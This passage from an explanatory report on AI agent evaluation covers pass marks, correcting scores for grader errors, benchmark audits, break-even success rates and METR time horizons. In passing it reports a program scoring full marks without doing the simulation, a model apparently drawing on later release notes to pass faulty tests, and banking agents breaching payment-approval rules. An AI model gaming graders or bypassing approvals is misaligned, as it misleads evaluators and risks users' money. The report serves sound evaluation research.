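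Agents' results can also suggest that a pass mark is unreachable. In one case, three models gave identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference answer. The reference used a scaling factor that the specification never defined, so no agent could have known it. But agreement between agents doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. In another case, four solutions agreed on a number that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the reference had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring its area, while the grading program had not.

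The probe cannot detect a mark that is too lenient, or a check that measures the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues found that a 134-line program could earn full marks on a fluid-flow task without simulating anything. It evaluated formulas printed in the specification and always reported zero for one of the error measures. Because its score was perfect, it would have passed at even the strictest pass mark.

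### Recomputing the results at other marks

If no mark is clearly right, evaluators can at least find out how much the choice matters. This is cheap because the runs already have scores. In Li and colleagues' test of 17 models on long command-line tasks, the overall success rate changed a great deal:

| Pass mark | Share of the 782 runs that pass |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 6.4% |
| 0.85 | 15.1% |

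The top model, Grok 4.5, completed 28.3% of the tasks at a pass mark of 0.95 and 19.6% at 1.0. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks at 0.95, but its best run scored 0.94.

Liu and colleagues chose their own pass marks and say that their results don't establish whether the conclusions would hold at other marks. Readers can test this for the 13 tasks on writing new software, using the published scores. The last column below counts only tasks where the agent passed every check.

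| Model | Tasks passed at the study's marks | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 13 | 12 |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 | 4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 2 |

The models stay in the same order apart from ties, so the comparison between them depends little on the pass marks, though the claim that two models pass all 13 tasks does. One task that accounts for the difference is a program for running industrial controllers, where a run could pass with eight out of ten checks. Each check requires an exact match with the reference output, so this lenient mark conflicts with the researchers' argument about percentages. Each score is also the best from a task's runs, usually only one or two, so small differences between models may be luck.

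METR made a similar check in its study of whether maintainers would merge patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being fit to merge, and METR recomputed its results with a pass mark of 80% progress. This is a fairly low bar. About 85% of the human patches reached it, while the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR describes the results at the two pass marks as very similar, which is true of the trend. At the lower mark, the maintainers' scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, compared with 9.6 at the original mark. The size of the gap between the two scores changed more. It shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8 before adjusting for how the human patches fared, and from 24.2 to roughly 18 after dividing by the human rate at each mark. METR's conclusion that the tests overstate how much of the work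 is usable holds at both marks, but the size of the overstatement depends on the mark.

Evaluators can also drop the pass mark and use the partial scores directly. When Kwa and colleagues did this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon came to nearly two hours. With pass marks, METR puts it at 56 minutes on the original tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the longer figure overstates the horizons of recent models, because averaging half the available credit is easier than matching human performance half the time. The two figures measure different things, so anyone comparing horizons across studies needs to know whether a pass mark was used.

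### Strict marks and sudden jumps

A strict pass mark can make steady progress look sudden, for example on a task with 20 independent steps where an agent has the same chance of success at each.

| Average partial score | Full passes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When an agent must get every step right to pass a long task, raising its success rate per step from 80% to 90% still leaves it with almost no passes. A further rise to 99% then increases the pass rate so much that it looks like a breakthrough.

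This effect was central to a dispute about language models. In 2022, several researchers reported "emergent" abilities, tasks on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. In arithmetic, for example, the usual measure gave credit only if every digit was right. When they measured how many changes it would take to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for near misses.

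Jason Wei, who had helped to popularise the idea of emergence, answered that people want the exact result on many tasks, such as arithmetic, where a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Du, Zeng and colleagues raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even when scored with measures that give partial credit. Strict scoring therefore explains many sudden jumps, but probably not all.

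Full-pass and partial scores are both useful for evaluating agents. A user who needs all 20 steps done gets little from an agent until its per-step reliability is very high, so the sudden rise in full passes accurately reflects that user's experience. Partial scores help predict when that rise will come, because they start to climb much earlier.

Pass marks don't seem to explain the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons. OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend when tasks were scored with pass marks, and Kwa and colleagues found that it stayed above the trend when they used partial scores. If anything, partial scores gave a steeper trend, although the researchers think this exaggerates the true rate because longer tasks are more likely to offer partial credit.

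## Measuring the grader's errors and correcting the score

A grader uses a pass mark to label each run a pass or a fail, and some of these labels are wrong. An evaluator who knows how often the grader errs can correct the agent's measured success rate. Two numbers describe the errors. The sensitivity, s, is the share of true successes that the grader passes, and f is the share of true failures that it passes, so 1 − f is the specificity. A perfect grader has s = 1 and f = 0.

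### Testing the grader on prepared answers

The easiest way to find errors is again to give the grader prepared answers. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for several agent benchmarks, producing further answers by slightly changing each task's reference solution. For the speed-up task, with a pass mark of 40 seconds, such a set could look like this.

| Prepared answer | Speed-up example | Correct verdict |
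|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | The author's 30-second program | Pass |
| Harmless variant | The same program with its functions in a different order | Pass |
| Near-miss | The same program, but wrong whenever an input is empty | Fail |
| No work | The unchanged 120-second program | Fail |

Near-misses are the most informative, because most graders reject an answer that contains no work. Zhang and colleagues make them by leaving out one step of the reference solution or by moving one value to a neighbouring one, which in a booking task could mean a flight one day later. They then apply five tests:

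1. The grader accepts the reference solution on the auditor's own machine. If it doesn't, the machine may be at fault, so they exclude the task instead of counting an error.
2. The grader accepts some answers and rejects others.
3. When the auditor deletes one of the grader's checks, the verdict on at least one answer changes. Otherwise the prepared answers don't test that check.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the grader or the prepared answer is wrong.
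5. Three repetitions give the same verdicts.

The fourth test can change the result a great deal. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the grader accepted 44 of 133 answers that the researchers had damaged mechanically, which would make f 0.33 if all 133 were wrong. When the researchers examined the 44 by hand, they found that 34 still met every requirement, in 15 cases because the damage had no effect on the result, and that ten were false passes. If the 89 rejections were all correct, the grader passed 10 of the 99 wrong answers, so f was about 0.10.

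An AI model can also read the grader's code and look for weaknesses, but its findings need checking. For 82 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, a model reported 723 faults, and a second model refuted all but 158. The researchers tested 70 on the real graders and confirmed 36. Most of the other tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks. In one confirmed case, the grader for a survival-analysis task accepted a solution whose survival times were random numbers.

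### Regrading real runs

Testing the grader on prepared answers shows only how it scores the mistakes someone thought to include. To find out how it scores an agent's actual work, experts have to regrade some of that work.

1. **Sample passes and fails separately, at random.** If an agent passes 90% of its runs, a plain random sample of 100 runs contains only about ten fails, which is too few to estimate how many were wrong.
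2. **Spread the sample over many tasks.** A faulty test tends to give the same wrong verdict every time, so ten runs of one task may contain little more information than one.
3. **Regrade blind.** As in any expert review, hide the grader's verdicts and the source of the work, and also hide the experts' verdicts from one another.
4. **Let the experts answer "broken task" or "unclear".** Otherwise they have to guess, and their guesses end up in the error rates.
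5. **Report the counts, the experts' agreement and a confidence interval.**

Raw agreement can look better than it is when most verdicts are the same. In the audit of 150 failed runs by Dong and colleagues, two groups of people agreed on 85.6% of the runs they both labelled. Most of these runs were genuine failures, so the groups would have agreed on about 65% by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

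κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.856 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. It is low partly because the sample deliberately included every run on which two AI judges had disagreed.

Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters who label every item. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends Fleiss' kappa for larger panels that give yes-or-no verdicts and Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing. Caban also proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy an agent. That threshold is a judgement, but reporting any chance-corrected agreement statistic would be an improvement, since 26 of the 55 papers in Caban's survey of agent evaluation reported none.

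Disagreement between experts also makes the error rate uncertain. On the 104 runs that both human groups and both AI judges labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one AI judge to 20.2% according to one human group. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't reflect this disagreement.

### What audits have found

OpenAI has published two large audits of coding benchmarks, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The table compares them with the two audits already mentioned. The last column matters most, because an audit can only find the kinds of error its sample contains.

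| Audit | What the auditors examined | Main result | Errors it could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 150 recorded failures by computer-use agents | 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong | False fails and broken tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prepared answers to 146 τ²-bench tasks | 57 tasks could not reject every wrong answer | Mostly false passes |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that its model o3 often failed | At least 59.4% had flawed tests | Mostly false fails |
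| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 | About 30% of all 731 tasks were broken | Both |

**Computer-use agents.** The 15.3% rate has a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, and it varied between benchmarks. On WebArena, graders that matched text too strictly rejected five good runs out of 23. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs on WorkArena, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

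Evaluators cannot use these results to correct an agent's success rate, because the sample contained only failures. Suppose an agent scores 60% and, as in the audit, 10.7% of its fails are really successes. If every pass is genuine, the true success rate is 64%. If 30% of the passes are false, it is 46%. Correcting only the false fails could therefore raise a score that should be lowered.

In 33 of the 57 faulty tasks in τ²-bench, the grader rejects an agent that does nothing, but it accepts at least one near-miss. On average it catches only 53% of the near-misses for these tasks, so an agent that skips a required step passes about half the time. The other 24 are airline tasks whose correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes, as in the original τ-bench. No grader rejected a harmless variant, but the variants were very mild, such as an extra request that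 only reads data. The graders might still reject an unusual but correct solution.

Zhang and colleagues found similar leniency in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, where the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution even after the researchers removed a block of its code. In MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, the problem is instead the AI judge that grades all 500 tasks. It changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it graded exactly the same answer twice, and it rejected a correct paraphrase on 47.

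OpenAI looked for faults in the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

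OpenAI called these "narrow" and "wide" tests. Both kinds reject correct work and so make agents look weaker than they are. The 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed.

**SWE-bench Pro.** An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). Most of the faults again make correct work fail, but some tests are so incomplete that unfinished work passes. Incomplete tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Only the flagged tasks were reviewed this way, so other tasks may also be broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the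 recommendation.

In METR's study of maintainers, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of 27 issues. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two samples were chosen differently. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. METR took failed patches from three projects without requiring repeated failure.

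The two organisations also counted different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject correct work, while METR counted issues where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would have merged. METR's count therefore excludes cases where a faulty test rejected a patch that was wrong anyway, or one that worked but was too badly written to merge. METR's 3.7% also comes from only 27 issues, so its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 18%.

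### Correcting the score with the grader's error rates

Let t be the agent's true success rate and p the rate that the grader reports. The grader passes a share s of the true successes and a share f of the true failures, so

p = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (p − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, which statisticians use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges. The correction requires s to be greater than f, meaning that the grader does better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition explicitly.

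Suppose a grader passes 90% of the runs that truly succeeded (s = 0.9) and 20% of those that failed (f = 0.2), and the resulting score is 60%. The true success rate is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 57%. The score is only 3 points too high because the errors nearly cancel. Out of 100 runs, the grader wrongly fails about six and wrongly passes about nine. If f is 0.35 instead, the same score implies a true rate of (0.6 − 0.35)/(0.9 − 0.35) = 45%, so it is 15 points too high.

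*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected scores are too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones. The grader's false passes and false fails cancel exactly when t = f/(f + 1 − s), which is 67% for the grader with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

| True success rate | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 40% | 48% |
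| 60% | 62% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 100% | 90% |

The grader's errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. A true gap of 20 points appears as 14, so an evaluator needs about twice as many runs to detect it.

### Correcting the score with audited verdicts

If experts have regraded random samples of the agent's own passes and fails, a simpler correction is available. Let a be the share of the passes that prove to be real successes, and b the share of the fails that do. Then

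t = p × a + (1 − p) × b

With 60% observed, a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, the true success rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%.

This audit correction doesn't divide by anything, so it always gives a possible result, which helps when the grader is very poor. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no defects in a batch of work by transaction agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. Because the judge passed everything, p = 1, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a success rate of at least 100%, whatever s and f are. Regrading a random sample of the passes could have revealed that some were false.

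The drawback is that a and b depend on how often the agent succeeds, so they apply only to the agent that the experts audited. With the earlier grader (s = 0.9 and f = 0.2), an agent with a true success rate of 57% has real successes in 86% of its passes and 14% of its fails. For an agent with a true rate of 20%, the shares are 53% and 3%. The grader gives this weaker agent a score of 34%, and an evaluator who reused the 86% and 14% would get a corrected score of 39%, nearly double the true rate.

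The Rogan–Gladen correction gives exactly 20%, as long as s and f are the same for both agents. It is therefore the one to use when the error rates come from prepared answers or another agent's runs. The audit correction is better when experts have regraded the agent's own work.

Evaluators can also work out s and f from an audit, but not by simply counting. Suppose experts regrade 100 passes and 100 fails and find 70 and 10 real successes. It is tempting to conclude that s = 70/80 = 0.88 and f = 30/120 = 0.25, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would then turn 60% into 56%. The right answer is still 46%. The sample is half fails, but only 40% of the agent's runs are, so the evaluator has to weight the counts by 0.6 and 0.4 first:

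- s = 0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.91
- f = 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.33

### How uncertain the corrected score is

The error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected score. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of agent runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers used to measure f and s. For the audit correction, with random samples of k₁ passes and k₀ fails, it is

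p² × a(1 − a)/k₁ + (1 − p)² × b(1 − b)/k₀ + (a − b)² × p(1 − p)/n

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The table assumes 400 agent runs and 100 answers or runs in each sample.

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60% | ±5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 | 57% | ±10 |
| Rogan–Gladen, s = 0.9 and f = 0.35 | 45% | ±14 |
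| Audit correction, a = 0.7 and b = 0.1 | 46% | ±7 |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest margin only because it leaves out the grader's errors. The Rogan–Gladen margins are wide because the formula divides by s − f, which magnifies every other uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small.

More agent runs reduce the margin only up to a point. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a margin of 7 points unless the evaluator also tested the grader on more answers. For an agent that usually fails, f matters more than s, so extra wrong answers are more useful than extra right ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

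The formulas assume independent runs. If runs of the same task share the same grading fault, the real margin is wider, and repeated resampling is a better way to find it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this method to an AI judge that compared pairs of items from the reviews of 82 scientific papers. An evaluator of agents could adapt it as follows:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with repeats, and recompute p from all runs of those tasks.
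2. Draw new values of s and f from the range that the calibration counts allow. In the study of reviewers, these counts were 61 correct verdicts out of 70 for s and 91 out of 94 for 1 − f.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

If p is lower than f, the correction gives a negative success rate. The study of reviewers sets such results to zero. That is sensible, but an evaluator should still report that the result was negative, because it may mean that f is wrong for this agent.

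### Why error rates change with the agent

The Rogan–Gladen correction can be reused for a new agent only if the grader's error rates are the same for both agents. This is doubtful when the new agent is stronger, because a weak agent often stops early or produces something obviously wrong, whereas a stronger one fails by a small margin. In the 33 τ²-bench tasks with lenient graders, f was 0 for an agent that did nothing and about 0.47 for near-misses. An evaluator who measures f = 0.2 on a weak agent will correct a stronger agent's score from 60% to 57%. If f has risen to 0.35 because the stronger agent's mistakes are harder to spot, the true score is 45%.

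The value of s can change too. A stronger agent may find valid solutions that the task's author didn't consider, and a strict grader will reject them. But its work may also be tidier and easier for an AI judge to recognise as correct, so it is hard to predict whether s will rise or fall.

An AI judge may also favour particular models. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of physics research, used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the agents' work and then Claude Opus 5.5 to regrade some of it. The two judges made the same decision on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's runs, but Opus was more lenient than Sol with runs by Claude models. Correcting every agent's score with the same pair of error rates would leave this favouritism in the comparison.

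The safest course is for experts to regrade a fresh sample for each new agent. If they have time for only a small sample and the agent is about to be deployed, they should regrade mostly passes, but they still need some fails to correct the success rate.

### The highest score an honest agent can reach

An agent that does every task correctly has t = 1, so its expected score is s. If s = 0.9, an agent can't expect to score above 90% by doing the work well. The missing 10% could come from the grader rejecting every correct solution on one task in ten, or half of the correct solutions on one task in five. Once the best agents score close to this cap, the remaining distance to 100% reflects the grader's errors rather than the agents' limitations.

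SWE-bench Verified seems to have reached that point. If no correct solution could pass the flawed 16.4% of its problems, the cap would be 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9% in February 2026. The cap is not exact, because an agent can guess or remember what a faulty test demands. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task does not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes.

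The best score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is probably above the cap. Excluding tasks whose main fault is incomplete tests, the engineers found 24.7% of tasks broken and the agents' review found 23.3%, which would put the cap at 75–77%. Some of the broken tasks may be passable with a lucky guess, the reviewers may have been too harsh, or models may have seen some solutions in training. OpenAI's figures don't show which explanation is right.

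The Rogan–Gladen correction can produce the same warning sign. If the grader passes 95% of attempts, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the corrected success rate is 107%. Evaluators should not simply round this down to 100%. Unless the excess is within the margin of error, either the error rates are wrong for this agent or the agent has passed tasks without doing them well, so evaluators should examine the passes.

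Repairing or removing faulty tasks raises the cap, but the score becomes more accurate only if auditors check passes as well as failures. If they look only at failures, they will remove false fails and keep false passes. In the example with a true success rate of 46%, four of every 100 runs are false fails. Removing just those four would raise the observed rate from 60% to 62.5%, further from the true rate.

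## Deciding what success rate to require

Once an evaluator has corrected a success rate for the grader's errors, whether it is high enough to act on depends on how valuable a success is and how bad a failure is. In a January post on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. By contrast, a mathematician with software that checks proofs can benefit from an agent that fails 99 times out of 100.

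### The break-even rate

Let B be the value of a success, L the loss from a failure and p the agent's true success rate. An average run is then worth pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L / (B + L)

Suppose a company gains $50 when an agent handles a refund request correctly and loses $450 when it doesn't. The break-even rate is 450/(450 + 50), or 90%. At a success rate of 95% the company gains $25 per request on average, and at 85% it loses $25.

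This assumes that the requests would otherwise go unanswered. If staff already handle them at an average gain of $20, the agent has to beat that average, and the required rate rises to 470/500, or 94%. Any fixed cost of running the agent also raises the required rate.

Review can greatly lower the required success rate. Suppose a reviewer costs $10 per request, catches 80% of failures before they do any damage and never rejects good work. An average request is then worth 50p − 0.2 × 450 × (1 − p) − 10 dollars, and the agent breaks even at a success rate of 71%. Review is often much quicker than doing the work. When Kwa and colleagues had maintainers grade solutions to issues in METR's own code, grading took 3.5 minutes on average, while fixing the issues took the maintainers between five minutes and nearly four hours. But the cost per failure may rise as agents improve. METR warns that an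 agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take people longer to sort out.

The same agent can need different success rates for different jobs. If it drafts replies that staff read before sending, a bad draft may cost $25 of their time, and the break-even rate is 33%. If a failure costs $1 million, the break-even rate is 99.995%, and demonstrating that would take about 60,000 runs. In that case it is better to limit the damage, for instance by capping the amount the agent can pay out, than to try to prove it reliable enough.

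The p in the formula is the true success rate. With the grader from the previous section, which passes 90% of real successes and 20% of real failures, an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time scores 83%. A company that compared this raw score with its 90% requirement would conclude that the agent loses money, when it breaks even.

### At least one success, or success every time

Some users need one good result from several attempts, while others need every attempt to work. Two measures with confusingly similar names cover these cases. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

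- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds
- pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that all k runs succeed

At a success rate of 80%, pass@8 is over 99.9% and pass^8 is 17%.

A high pass@k helps only if the user can tell which run succeeded. An agent that succeeds in 20% of its runs has a pass@8 of 83%. But if the user reruns the agent until the grader above accepts a run, that run is a real success only 53% of the time, because most runs fail and the grader passes some of them by mistake.

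The formulas also assume that p is the same for every task. If it varies, an average success rate can hide very different agents:

| Pattern of success | Average success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | Over 99.9% | 17% |
| Always on half the tasks, 60% on the rest | 80% | Over 99.9% | 51% |
| Always on four-fifths of the tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

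The last agent is the easiest to use if someone can identify the tasks it always fails and give those to people. Trying each task a few times would identify them. The first agent's tasks can't be sorted this way, because any of them can fail on any day.

Real agents mix these patterns. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent built on GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%. It passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who knows only the 50% figure would learn a lot by running the agent a few times on the task they care about.

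*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on the retail tasks but passed only 25% of the tasks in all eight runs. If every task were equally hard, the second figure would be about 2% (0.61⁸). The paper calls the 25% "pass@8", but it is pass^8, because pass@k can never be lower than the success rate of a single run.

To estimate pass^k for one task, an evaluator divides the number of ways to choose k passing runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. If six of eight runs pass, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the observed 75% would give 56%, which is slightly too high. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks. Rupawalla used this method for the banking tasks in which agents work with a simulated manager, and also counted the tasks that each model never passed, which is enough to calculate pass@8.

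| Model | Full passes | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none every time. Sol passed 14 at least once, including five that it passed every time. Sol is the better choice for a bank that wants to hand over a few routine jobs, while Grok is better for a team that can check the results and try again. Opus has the highest full-pass rate, although it does not lead in either the number of tasks passed at least once or the number passed every time.

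### How many runs are enough

A success rate from a few runs is very uncertain. If x of n runs pass and r = x/n, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a share, runs between

[r + z²/(2n) ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For eight passes in ten runs, the interval extends from 49% to 94%, so the company with the 90% break-even rate can't tell from ten runs whether it would make or lose money with this agent. In the speed-up example, five of the eight runs pass at a mark of 40 seconds. That is above a required rate of 50%, but the interval extends from 31% to 86%, so the agent's true success rate could be below 50%.

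When a mistaken deployment would do serious harm, it makes sense to require that the low end of the plausible range, not just the estimate, exceed the required rate. A test of this needs the fewest runs if it allows no failures. If the true rate were only 95%, an agent would pass 59 runs in a row 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so 59 straight passes show with 95% confidence that the rate is higher.

| Success rate to be exceeded | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
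|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The shortest test is the most likely to reject a good agent. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail at least once in 59 runs about 45% of the time. A test of 181 runs that allows four failures gives the same protection against passing a 95% agent, and a 99% agent passes it 96% of the time. The evaluator must set the number of runs and allowed failures in advance, since an agent that gets a new test after every failed one will eventually pass.

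The same arithmetic applies to harmful actions. On nine of the banking tasks that require approval for a payment, Grok made the payment in 67 runs and never breached the approval rules, while the other three models breached them in 18–27% of the runs in which they made the payment. Even if the 67 runs were independent, Grok's true breach rate could be as high as 4.4%. Rupawalla concludes that none of these agents should yet do financial work unsupervised.

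The runs are not independent, however, because they come from only nine tasks. Passing one task 59 times in a row is good evidence about that task but very little about others. Rupawalla therefore calculated intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's eight runs together. Sol's full-pass rate of 42.5% has an interval from 25.5% to 59.5%. If all 200 runs had been independent, the interval would have been seven points either way instead of 17. For judging how Sol would do on new banking tasks, the 200 runs give about as much information as 32 independent runs. Extra money is usually better spent on more tasks than on more runs per task, unless the aim is to measure consistency.

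### METR's time horizon

A single success rate depends heavily on which tasks are in the benchmark. METR's time horizon tries to get around this by reporting the length of task at which an agent reaches a chosen success rate. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or an estimate if nobody has succeeded.
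2. The agent attempts each task several times, nowadays six, and each run passes or fails at the task's pass mark.
3. A computer fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

success rate at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

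Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. Otherwise, a family of 20 near-identical tasks would count as much as 20 unrelated ones.

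The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long the task takes a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster. By the break-even formula, a success rate of 50% is enough only when a failure costs no more than a success is worth, so a company can't hand over every task shorter than the 50% horizon.

According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. Even so, the estimates are rough. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

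### Horizons at higher success rates

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for models released up to early 2025. The gap can be wider for later models. In a March analysis of its methods, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

Ord offers a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a person would take. Its success rate then halves with every additional h minutes, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

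success rate at length t = 0.5^(t/h)

If the task gets twice as long, the success rate is squared. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. One would expect this if long tasks consist of many steps and the agent can't recover from a mistake in any of them.

Ord judges that this curve, which has one adjustable number, fits METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve, which has two, but he did not test the fit formally. People's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than his model predicts. People succeeded on 50% of tasks at about 1.5 hours, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the pattern may come from pooling people of different ability.

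The two curves can agree at 50% but differ greatly at high success rates. The table shows both curves for a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with β set to 0.6 to match METR's 80% figure for Opus 4.6. METR does not publish 90% or 99% horizons.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
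| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

Somebody who needs 99% reliability would learn almost nothing from the 50% horizon, because any estimate of the 99% horizon extrapolated from it depends on the choice of curve. METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, close to the 299 failure-free runs in the earlier table. Its whole suite has about 230 tasks. Broken tasks are an even bigger obstacle. If the scoring wrongly rejects good work on 2% of tasks, no agent can get above 98%, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

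METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the ones it reports, since the 50% horizon in the original study doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. Ord calculates that, if the doubling time is seven months and the chance of failure is constant, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of four months, the delay would be about two years. Both estimates rely on extrapolating the curve well beyond the data.

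### How firm the horizons are

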